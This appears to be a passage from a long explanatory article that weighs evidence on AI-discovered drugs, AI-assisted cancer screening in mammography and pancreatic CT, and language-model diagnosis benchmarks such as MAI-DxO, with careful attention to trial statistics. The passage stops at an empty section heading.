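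Although zasocitinib is good evidence that computers help chemists make a better molecule, it is hardly any evidence that AI can find a treatment experts have missed. Nimbus, which identified the drug, had already worked on its target, TYK2, for a decade when regulators approved Sotyktu in 2022, according to BioPharma Dive. That approval confirmed that blocking TYK2 helps patients. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will call it the first AI drug, but Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, told PharmaVoice that this is "not the term I would use" for a compound the company identified in 2020.

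If new uses for existing drugs count, an AI-discovered treatment has already been approved. In February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used software that connects facts from medical papers to look for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19. The company proposed baricitinib, an arthritis pill. In the British RECOVERY trial, 12% of hospital patients who received baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who did not. The FDA approved this use in 2022. The method resembles Swanson's work on fish oil, but this time large trials followed. Doctors were already trying other drugs that calm the immune system in COVID-19, so they might well have tried baricitinib without the software.

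### Screening a library

To screen drugs with AI, researchers test a modest number of molecules, train a model on the results and use it to rank a much larger collection. The classic example is halicin, which Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues at MIT reported in 2020. They tested 2,335 molecules on the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and about 5% stopped its growth. They then trained a neural network that treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. The network repeatedly updates its description of each atom using the atoms next to it, then combines these descriptions to estimate the chance that the molecule will stop the bacterium from growing.

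The researchers used the network to rank about 6,000 existing compounds and tested the top 99. 51 of them worked, a success rate roughly ten times the original. The researchers chose halicin because it looked unlike any known antibiotic and another model predicted low toxicity. Chemists had first studied it as a possible diabetes drug. It killed many resistant bacteria in the laboratory and cleared two kinds of infection in mice. More than six years later, it does not appear to have entered a human trial.

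A high success rate in screening doesn't mean the finds are new. pharmaphorum's *AI spots drugs that may be repurposed for priority pathogen* (2026) describes how Pedro Ballester's team at Imperial College London used three models to narrow almost 7,000 drugs to 11 candidates against a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Nine of the 11 strongly reduced its growth. The most striking, thiostrepton, remained potent against resistant strains, but chemists have known this antibiotic since the 1950s and vets already use it. Models trained on known antibiotics tend to favour molecules that resemble them.

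### Generating new molecules

Screening can only find molecules already in the collection. In August 2025 Collins's group reported antibiotics that AI had designed from scratch using two methods.

The researchers began their search for a gonorrhoea drug with a fragment, a small piece of a molecule. They used a trained model to score some 45 million fragments for activity against the bacterium, removed those likely to be toxic or too similar to existing antibiotics, and chose one. Two programs then built about seven million complete molecules around it. One made small chemical changes, such as adding or swapping groups of atoms. The other was trained on known molecules to complete a fragment. After further filtering, the researchers asked chemical suppliers whether they could make 80 of the designs, and they could make only two. One of these, NG1, killed resistant gonorrhoea in the laboratory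 and reduced infection in mice. It seems to interfere with a protein that the bacterium needs to build its outer membrane and that no existing antibiotic targets.

To target MRSA, a *Staphylococcus* resistant to many antibiotics, the group used the programs to design molecules without a starting fragment. The programs produced more than 29 million designs, and the group had 22 of them made. Six worked well in the laboratory, and the best, DN1, cleared a skin infection in mice. Phare Bio, a non-profit, has been working on improved versions of both drugs, but neither seems to have reached a human trial.

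NG1 and DN1 are better examples than zasocitinib of compounds that nobody had proposed, but they are years behind it in development. Antibiotics also suit this approach unusually well because researchers can test them in a dish on the same bacteria that infect patients, and few other diseases allow such a direct laboratory test.

### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs for no known reason and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. Standard drugs slow the scarring but don't stop it. Rentosertib, a drug designed to treat the disease, is the fullest test so far of what AI can contribute, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the drug.

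The target is TNIK, a protein involved in scarring (fibrosis) and inflammation. According to AIAIAI.FYI, one of the drug's lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. But biologists knew from cancer research that TNIK acts in the Wnt signalling pathway, and others had connected that pathway with lung scarring. A specialist could have made the link by combining the two findings, though apparently nobody did.

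To design the drug, researchers needed the structure of the site where TNIK normally binds ATP, the cell's fuel. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the AI then generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds with a particular amino acid there, and that the design included a water-repelling part to fill a deep pocket nearby. Chemists design many drugs against this family of proteins in much the same way, so the choice of target was more original than the design of the molecule. Insilico took about 18 months to get from target to drug candidate, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, and then tested the candidate for safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

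The Phase IIa trial, an early Phase II trial that mainly tested safety, enrolled 71 patients in China. Seventeen took a placebo, and three groups of 18 took different doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks. The investigators also measured how much air patients could blow out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group that took 60 mg once a day, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 ml. In the placebo group it fell by 20.3 ml, with an interval from a fall of 116.1 ml to a rise of 75.6 ml.

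The groups differ by about 119 ml. Combining the two intervals gives a margin of error of roughly 130 ml either way, so the true difference could be anything from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three dose groups, and the best result among several small groups tends to overstate the true effect.

Seven of the 18 patients on the top dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo, though the investigators thought that few of these events came from the drug. *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) notes that only 12 of the 18 (67%) completed the treatment, compared with 88% on placebo. Seven patients stopped because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, a standard fibrosis drug. Patients who took no standard fibrosis drugs gained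 187.8 ml, but they were only part of an already small group. A conference review, *ERS Congress 2025*, reports this subgroup's gain, rounded to 188 ml, as the gain for "the treatment group".

Other experimental drugs have produced similar early results. According to the same review, lung capacity rose by 23 ml over 36 weeks in patients taking buloxibutid and fell by 114 ml in the control group, a difference of 137 ml. Later trials often don't confirm such results. Pamrevlumab slowed the loss of lung capacity in a Phase II trial with about 100 patients, then failed in Phase III in 2023.

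Rentosertib's Phase III trial began in September 2026. AIAIAI.FYI lists about 320 patients at 47 centres in China, who will take the drug or a placebo for a year. If the groups are equal and patients' results vary as much as they did in Phase IIa, the margin of error should shrink from 130 ml to about 40 ml, or to somewhat above 40 ml because results diverge over a year. The main results are due around October 2029. A good result would be the strongest evidence yet that AI can find a cause of disease that specialists had overlooked.

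### Success rates

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published the first careful count of how AI-discovered drugs fare in trials, which *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarizes. They looked at drugs from more than 100 companies founded on AI and found 75 that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 with Phase I results, 21 had succeeded (about 87%), as had four of the ten with Phase II results.

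Four successes out of ten is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%, so the true rate could be far below the industry's or more than twice as high. If ordinary drugs pass Phase II 29% of the time, a group of ten would have at least four successes about a third of the time.

In 2026 PYMNTS reported a Phase II success rate of 45% for companies founded on AI, compared with 29% for the industry, and said that the clinical data were limited. An earlier version of this comparison, from the research firm PitchBook, gave 40% and 29%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reported that the 40% was based on ten completed trials. One more successful trial would raise it to 45%.

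Whether AI-discovered drugs appear to do better in Phase II depends heavily on what they are compared with. About 40% of them passed. Jayatunga and colleagues took the industry's historical rate to be about 40% as well, and concluded that AI-discovered drugs did no better. PitchBook used a more recent industry average of 29% and concluded that they did better. Roland's comparison is fairer because it is between small companies that use AI and similar ones that don't. In the most recent three years, the AI group's drugs passed Phase I 75% of the time, substantially more often than the other group's, but did about the same in Phase II. The sample was again small.

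Even the Phase I advantage is uncertain. Jayatunga and colleagues compared the 87% success rate they found for AI-discovered drugs (21 of 24) with historical rates of 40% to 65%. But according to the FDA's guide to drug development, which AIAIAI.FYI cites, about 70% of drugs move on from Phase I. That figure is just inside the 95% confidence interval for the AI-discovered drugs, which runs from about 69% to 96%.

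The choice of drugs also matters. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes pursue well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Jayatunga and colleagues also included existing drugs with new uses, many of which had already passed safety tests. They counted only companies founded on AI, which leaves out most of what large drug makers do with the same tools. These counts can't show how the same companies would have done if they had chosen the same targets but designed the molecules without AI.

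Still, AI may be producing molecules with better drug-like properties, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests. A model can learn from thousands of measured compounds how the body absorbs and clears a drug, but there are far fewer examples of drug targets that succeeded or failed in people.

A higher Phase I success rate would help even if nothing else changed. At the rough industry rates from the first section, nine in 100 candidates pass all three phases. Raising the Phase I rate from 50% to 87% would increase that to about 15. But companies would still have to run nearly six Phase II programmes, which take much of the money and time, for each drug that passed Phase III. PitchBook's more hopeful estimate, that the overall chance of success could rise from about 8% to 18%, assumes a higher Phase II success rate too. Without that, the figure would be about 13%.

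It would take about 70 completed Phase II trials to distinguish a true success rate of 45% from one of 29%. Dhruv Jayanth, one of Jayatunga's co-authors, expects AI to improve results in the later phases as companies get better at choosing targets (Jayanth, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*). Predictions of cures within a decade depend on that improvement, because designing molecules faster does not raise the Phase II success rate.

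### Drugs that failed

Promising early results can fade, as they did for Recursion's REC-994. To find a treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain, the company used software to compare images of diseased cells and picked a known compound that made them look healthier. In a Phase II trial with about 60 patients, brain scans after a year suggested that the higher dose was shrinking the clusters. Longer follow-up did not confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025. *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes the outcome to limited efficacy. Rentosertib's lung-capacity figures come from a trial of about the same size that lasted only 12 weeks.

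Verge Genomics used AI to analyse tissue from patients with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and chose a drug target from the results. Starting from human tissue was meant to avoid misleading laboratory models, and is close to what Jack Scannell recommends. The drug, VRG50635, nevertheless failed to get beyond an early trial, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). One failure is weak evidence against the approach, especially in a disease for which nearly every drug has failed, but it shows that patient data alone don't guarantee a good target.

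BenevolentAI, which had proposed baricitinib, failed with its own eczema drug, BEN-2293. Exscientia, another early AI company, stopped developing its cancer drug EXS-21546 after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type had little effect. If the drug's target was wrong, better chemistry could not have made it work.

Some failures are harder to classify. Exscientia and a Japanese partner designed DSP-1181, which in 2020 became one of the first AI-designed drugs to enter trials. Its development stopped after Phase I despite a favourable safety profile, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether the definition requires only passing the safety test or also moving on to Phase II. With only 24 drugs in the count, a few such decisions can shift the success rate by ten percentage points.

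About nine in ten drug candidates of any kind fail, so none of this makes AI-discovered drugs unusually bad. But a few approvals won't show that they do better than other drugs. In March 2026, researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates still in testing, which leaves out those that companies had already abandoned. If all 129 were just starting Phase I and did no better than ordinary drugs, about a dozen would still pass all three phases. Some are already further along, so the number that pass should be higher.

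AIAIAI.FYI's list, last checked on 18 November 2026, includes no drug discovered or designed by AI that has full FDA approval. That is unlikely to change by the end of December, because the ruling on zasocitinib is not due until 2027. The next large test after zasocitinib is GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines says it optimized with AI so that patients need an injection only every six months. Two Phase III trials, each planned for 786 people, should report in late 2028 or early 2029. An approved asthma drug already blocks the same target, so those trials will mainly show whether AI can improve on a known treatment. Rentosertib, with results due later in 2029, will test a target that AI chose.

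## Whether AI sees disease in scans and signals that doctors miss

Narrow AI models can now detect some cancers on scans in which specialists see nothing wrong. The patient benefits only if doctors believe the warning, find the disease and treat it. Early treatment must also work better than later treatment would have, and the cancer must be one that would have done harm. Researchers have tracked several of these steps in a large randomised trial of breast screening. For pancreatic cancer, where an early warning could matter most, nearly all the evidence comes from old scans.

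### Learning from outcomes

To train an image model, developers give it a scan, and it produces a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of disease. A program compares this number with the right answer, called the label, and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the error. It repeats this for many thousands of scans.

A model trained on scans labelled with radiologists' opinions learns to predict what a radiologist would say. It may be more consistent than any one of them, but it will also learn to overlook a kind of tumour that they all overlook. Labels can instead record what happened to the patient, such as the result of a biopsy or a cancer that appeared two years later. A scan that every radiologist cleared is then labelled as cancer if the patient turned out to have it, so the model can learn to detect cancers that radiologists miss.

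Many systems learn from both doctors' readings of scans and evidence of whether the patient had the disease. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe a breast-screening system whose developers used more than two million images. The labels came from radiologists' reports and markings and from biopsies, and the developers used later screening rounds to confirm that mammograms labelled normal had been normal.

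AI can find information in medical images that doctors can't see, but that information may be of little use to them. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a model on photographs of the retina from more than 280,000 people, using facts from each person's records as labels. Given new photographs of a man and a woman, the model could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had no way of doing this. The model also estimated people's ages to within about three years on average. But when it predicted who would have a heart attack or stroke within five years, it did no better than a standard risk calculator that uses facts such as age and blood pressure.

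### Shortcuts

A model can also predict the label from signs of the hospital or scanner instead of the disease. John Zech and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with a model trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospitals. About a third of the patients at one hospital had pneumonia, compared with about one in 100 at the other. On new X-rays from the same hospitals, the model ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have achieved 86%. On X-rays from a third institution, the model's figure fell to 82%.

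A model trained on patient outcomes can still learn shortcuts, such as recognising which scanner took an image. A randomised trial is a stronger check for this than a test at another hospital, because the same clinics and machines serve both groups, so a model that only relied on that shortcut would not help anyone find more cancers.

### The Swedish trial

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial compared this with a system in which AI decided how many radiologists should read each one. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that software randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other between April 2021 and December 2022.

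In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists were to call back any woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists were supposed to display only after finishing their own reading.

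| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The true increase could be anywhere from 9% to 51%, but chance is very unlikely to explain all of it. The trial cannot separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the instruction about the riskiest 1%. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had forecast in 2016 that AI would soon outdo radiologists.

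The rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, is a better test of whether earlier detection helps. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that they make up around 30% of cancers in screened women and tend to be aggressive. If AI finds dangerous cancers that radiologists would have missed, there should be fewer interval cancers.

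*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse. Confirming a true reduction of 12% would have required nearly 600,000 women in each group.

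Some accounts of the trial claim more than this, such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Among the interval cancers, 38 in the AI group were larger than two centimetres or more advanced, compared with 48 in the other group, a gap that could easily arise by chance. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant but still supports AI-assisted reading. That seems right, since AI-assisted reading found more cancers with half the staff time and no more false alarms.

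AI may never catch most interval cancers, because some grow too fast or leave no trace on the earlier mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an old and a new version of a commercial system on past Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers.

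### The German study

PRAIM followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, where two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI system, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. It also identified the most suspicious 1.5%, and if a radiologist judged one of these normal, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

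Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, report that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. Radiologists called back slightly fewer women in the AI group.

Those figures depend on a large statistical correction. Before correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, and some used it for mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the difficult ones. The AI group therefore had too many easy cases. To correct for this, the researchers dropped their original analysis plan and gave more weight to cases that were about equally likely to be read with or without the AI software.

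The correction is plausible, because the researchers knew the direction of the bias and a check with an imaginary treatment found no sign of leftover bias. The safety net provides more direct evidence, since radiologists who accepted its alerts diagnosed 204 cancers. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the corrected difference of one per 1,000, though the second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. But radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms in the AI group that the system had tagged as normal.

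### Cancers that would never have done harm

Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. Unlike a false alarm, it leads to treatment, and neither the woman nor her doctor can tell that she didn't need it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives published estimates from about 10% of cancers to more than 50%, depending on the method.

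The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Only some cases become invasive, according to *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ*, but doctors can't reliably tell which. They therefore treat DCIS whenever they find it, according to *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis*.

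In PRAIM, DCIS accounted for most of the extra cancers found with AI. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group also had more of the slowest-growing invasive cancers and fewer of the fastest-growing. The Swedish figures are more reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, and about half of those 23 were high-grade, the kind most likely to progress.

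Random assignment should have given the two Swedish groups about the same number of cancers. Yet doctors found 76 more at screening with AI and only 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards, so the AI group had 420 diagnoses in about two years and the other group had 355. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 65. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and the others would never have caused harm. If AI mostly finds cancers early, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screening, but if it mostly overdiagnoses, the gap in total diagnoses will remain.

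Overdiagnosis also inflates measured sensitivity, because a harmless cancer found at screening counts as a success. Gommers and colleagues report that screening found 80.5% of all diagnosed cancers with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355). If all 65 extra cancers in the AI group were harmless, excluding them would lower sensitivity with AI to 273 of 355, or about 77%, and shrink its advantage from nearly seven percentage points to about three.

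No trial has yet shown that AI-supported screening saves lives. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the randomised evidence for higher detection comes from one trial of one system in one country. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, adds in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial used one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

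### Pancreatic cancer before anyone can see it

Pancreatic cancer rarely causes symptoms until it has spread, so earlier detection could make a large difference. In 2023 researchers introduced PANDA, a model that looks for the disease on CT scans taken without the injected dye that makes tumours easier to see. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* reports that they trained it on 3,208 patients and tested it on 6,239 from ten centres. Its sensitivity was about 34 percentage points higher than the average radiologist's, and its specificity was about six points higher. It also outperformed radiologists who had scans with the dye, according to *Challenges of early detection of pancreatic cancer*. But most of the tumours in PANDA's tests were already visible, so the result shows that it outperforms experts at a task they can do.

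Scans taken before diagnosis are a harder test. Researchers take people with pancreatic cancer who had a CT scan for another reason months or years earlier, and check whether that scan already showed a sign of the disease. *Predicting Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Occurrence Up to 10 Years in Advance* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looked for a sign in the main duct of the pancreas. *Accelerated Pancreatic Volume Loss as a Potential Pre-Diagnostic Imaging Biomarker* used AI to measure the whole organ and found that it shrank faster in 40 people who later developed cancer than in 61 who did not. The difference was detectable more than a year before diagnosis.

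The most prominent result comes from REDMOD, the Mayo Clinic's AI for detecting pancreatic cancer. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (Mukherjee et al., 2026) describes how it outlines the pancreas on a scan and combines 40 measures of texture, such as how brightness varies between neighbouring points at different scales, into a risk score. The test included 63 people who were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer between three months and about three years after the scan, and 430 people who stayed free of it. Radiologists had originally seen nothing suspicious on any of the 63 scans. REDMOD flagged 73% of them, a median of 475 days before diagnosis, while two specialist radiologists who looked again flagged 39%.

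This is a better candidate for a beyond-expert result than most, because the scans were labelled by whether the patient later became ill, and the experts had two chances to see the disease. But with only 63 cancers, the true sensitivity could be from about 61% to 82%. REDMOD also wrongly flagged about 19% of healthy people, and GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* reports that the radiologists had higher specificity in some comparisons. REDMOD's higher sensitivity may therefore come partly from a lower threshold for flagging scans.

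Part of REDMOD's score may come from recognising older people, because the pancreas changes with age in ways that show on a scan. The researchers matched the groups by age, but according to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, people who later had cancer were 69 on average and the comparison group 64. REDMOD's specificity stayed above 80% on scans from other institutions, which makes it less likely that the model relies on features of a single hospital's scans, but it could still be relying on age.

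### Twelve true alarms and a thousand false ones

Doctors diagnose pancreatic cancer in about 13 of every 100,000 Americans a year, after adjusting for age. If 100,000 people had a scan and 13 had the disease, a test with 90% sensitivity would flag about 12 of them. Even at 99% specificity, it would also flag 1% of the other 99,987, or about 1,000 people. Only about one alarm in 86 would be correct.

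The table repeats the calculation with REDMOD's sensitivity of 73% and specificity of 81%. The high-risk group is hypothetical, and 3% of its members have cancer that will later be diagnosed.

| People scanned (100,000 in each row) | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population, 90% and 99% | 12 | 1,000 | 1.2% |
| General population, REDMOD | 9 | 18,900 | 0.05% |
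| High-risk group, REDMOD | 2,190 | 18,300 | 11% |
| Same mix as REDMOD's test, REDMOD | 9,330 | 16,500 | 36% |

REDMOD's developers therefore want to use it on people at high risk, such as those with newly diagnosed diabetes, rather than on everyone. Higher specificity would help even more. PANDA reached 99.9% specificity in a retrospective test on 20,530 consecutive patients. That specificity would cut false alarms in the general population from 1,000 to 100, so about one alarm in ten would be correct.

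Doctors also need a way to follow up when AI flags a scan. A woman with a suspicious mammogram can usually get a clear answer from more images and perhaps a biopsy. Ajit Goenka, who leads the REDMOD work, told GI & Hepatology News that no equivalent procedure exists for a pancreas that looks normal. Doctors could watch the patient more closely or pass an ultrasound probe down the throat and take a tissue sample, but they might not know where to put the needle. The Mayo team is studying whether the signal comes from where the tumour later appears, according to Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026).

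Survival figures can make early detection look better than it is. Doctors count survival from diagnosis, so if they find a cancer 475 days earlier and the patient still dies on the same date, recorded survival rises by 1.3 years. *Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma* cites a median survival of 9.8 years for cancers found in high-risk people under regular surveillance, compared with 1.5 years for others. Earlier diagnosis dates alone can't explain a gap that large, but surveillance also tends to catch slower-growing cancers. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* found no imaging study in which AI had led to earlier-stage diagnosis or longer survival. Mayo's prospective trial, AI-PACED, should provide some of this evidence by repeatedly scanning people with new diabetes and recording false alarms and outcomes.

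### Why correct advice often goes to waste

In a 2023 study, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI model that was more accurate than most of the radiologists. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' assessments. The radiologists gave the model too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated its prediction as independent of theirs, although both came from the same image, so they became too confident when the two matched.

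PRAIM shows why ignoring an alert can be reasonable. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, of which only 19% led to a cancer diagnosis. A radiologist who has followed up several alerts and found nothing has grounds to doubt the next one, and correct alerts initially look much the same as wrong ones. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts flagged real cancers, but Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

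Telling doctors to trust AI more would create the opposite problem, with doctors accepting its mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the most experienced classified about 45% correctly and the least experienced about 20%.

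A radiologist can look again at a spot that software has circled on a mammogram. With REDMOD there may be nothing to see, so the doctor must accept or reject its score without being able to check it. The benefits of AI are therefore hardest to realise when it detects disease that experts can't see.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them work on it together. The MASAI trial partly divided the work this way, using AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and radiologists would have called back 15% fewer women. But screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among those mammograms.

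### Losing the skill

Doctors may also get worse at the task after AI has helped them with it for a while. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the fields with the strongest evidence that AI helps. During a colonoscopy, software highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the doctor removes them.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had begun using AI software in colonoscopies in late 2021. They looked only at colonoscopies done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggest that doctors who had grown used to the software paid less attention without it.

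The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Even with the software switched on, the detection rate in the later period was only about 25%, below the earlier rate without it. This suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were busier. It would also be surprising for such experienced doctors to lose skill within three months, though they could plausibly become less attentive that quickly.

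If the effect is real, hospitals could measure it by switching the software off on randomly chosen days. The question also matters for breast screening, because radiologists who adopt the Swedish method would read 44% fewer mammograms, and read those with AI help, but would still have to catch the cancers that the AI scores as low risk.

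## Whether AI reasons through patients' cases better than doctors

AI systems now beat doctors by wide margins at diagnosing patients from written cases. It is much less clear whether this advantage carries over to a clinic, where patients may not mention the symptom that matters, doctors may ignore the AI's advice, and few patients have rare diseases. In the 1970s, the program MYCIN did as well as specialists on written cases, yet doctors never used it routinely. Language models are far easier to consult, and researchers have begun to test them on real patients.

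### How MAI-DxO works through a case

The largest margins over doctors come from Microsoft's MAI-DxO. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the system and the test they built for it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025 into interviews. The diagnostician, human or machine, first sees two or three sentences. One case opens with a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina who has a fever and too little oxygen in his blood. The diagnostician can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full record and reveals a finding only when the diagnostician specifically asks for it.

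MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, with a probability for each, and the second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. After each round, the panel decides whether to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis.

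Suppose the panel puts the probability of poisoning at 10%, and a blood test is positive in 95% of poisonings and 5% of cases of the other possible illnesses. A positive result would raise the probability to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%. A brain scan that would look normal whichever illness the patient had would cost more and leave the probabilities unchanged.

In one published case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had secretly drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With MAI-DxO's instructions, the same model considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitizer and confirmed the answer with a blood test, for $795 in all.

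Those prices come from an American health system's price list, with $300 added for each visit. Another language model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis. Doctors who graded 112 diagnoses by hand disagreed with this model on five, and thought it too strict on four.

### The October 2026 results

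In the 2025 version of the study, MAI-DxO got 85.5% of the cases right at its best setting, while 21 generalist doctors averaged about 20%. Nori and colleagues didn't let the doctors look anything up, partly because the cases are online. *Science* published a peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026, which added 325 emergency cases and a test of doctors who could use reference materials.

On the 304 published cases, MAI-DxO scored 83.2% and generalist doctors with references scored 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Doctors without references averaged 22.3%, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft DxO, l’IA che fa diagnosi come un medico in visita*. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. References raised the doctors' score on the published cases by about 14 percentage points,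 which suggests that the 2025 rules made the gap look wider than it was, though it is still about 47 points. MAI-DxO still got 79.6% right when the researchers cut its average spending per case from about €4,700 to €1,100.

Most of this diagnostic ability comes from the underlying language model. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* and Inc. Russia give scores for several models with and without the five-doctor panel.

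| Model and cases | Model alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, published cases | 46.4% | nearly 69% |
| GPT-5, published cases | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5, published cases | 72% | nearly 87% |
| GPT-5.5, emergency cases | about 85% | about 85% |

Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, beat the doctors' 36% without the panel. The panel raised GPT-5's score by only about four points, though it also cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000. On the emergency cases, the panel made no clear difference to accuracy or cost. Microsoft's researchers reply that gains shrink as models approach the highest score the test allows, and a spokesperson said the panel is meant to improve accuracy and cost together. That is a fair answer for GPT-5, but GPT-5.5's result is harder to explain because, without the panel, it did worse than GPT-5 despite being newer. Presumably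 it handled the interview worse, since it is unlikely to know less medicine.

### What the doctors were up against

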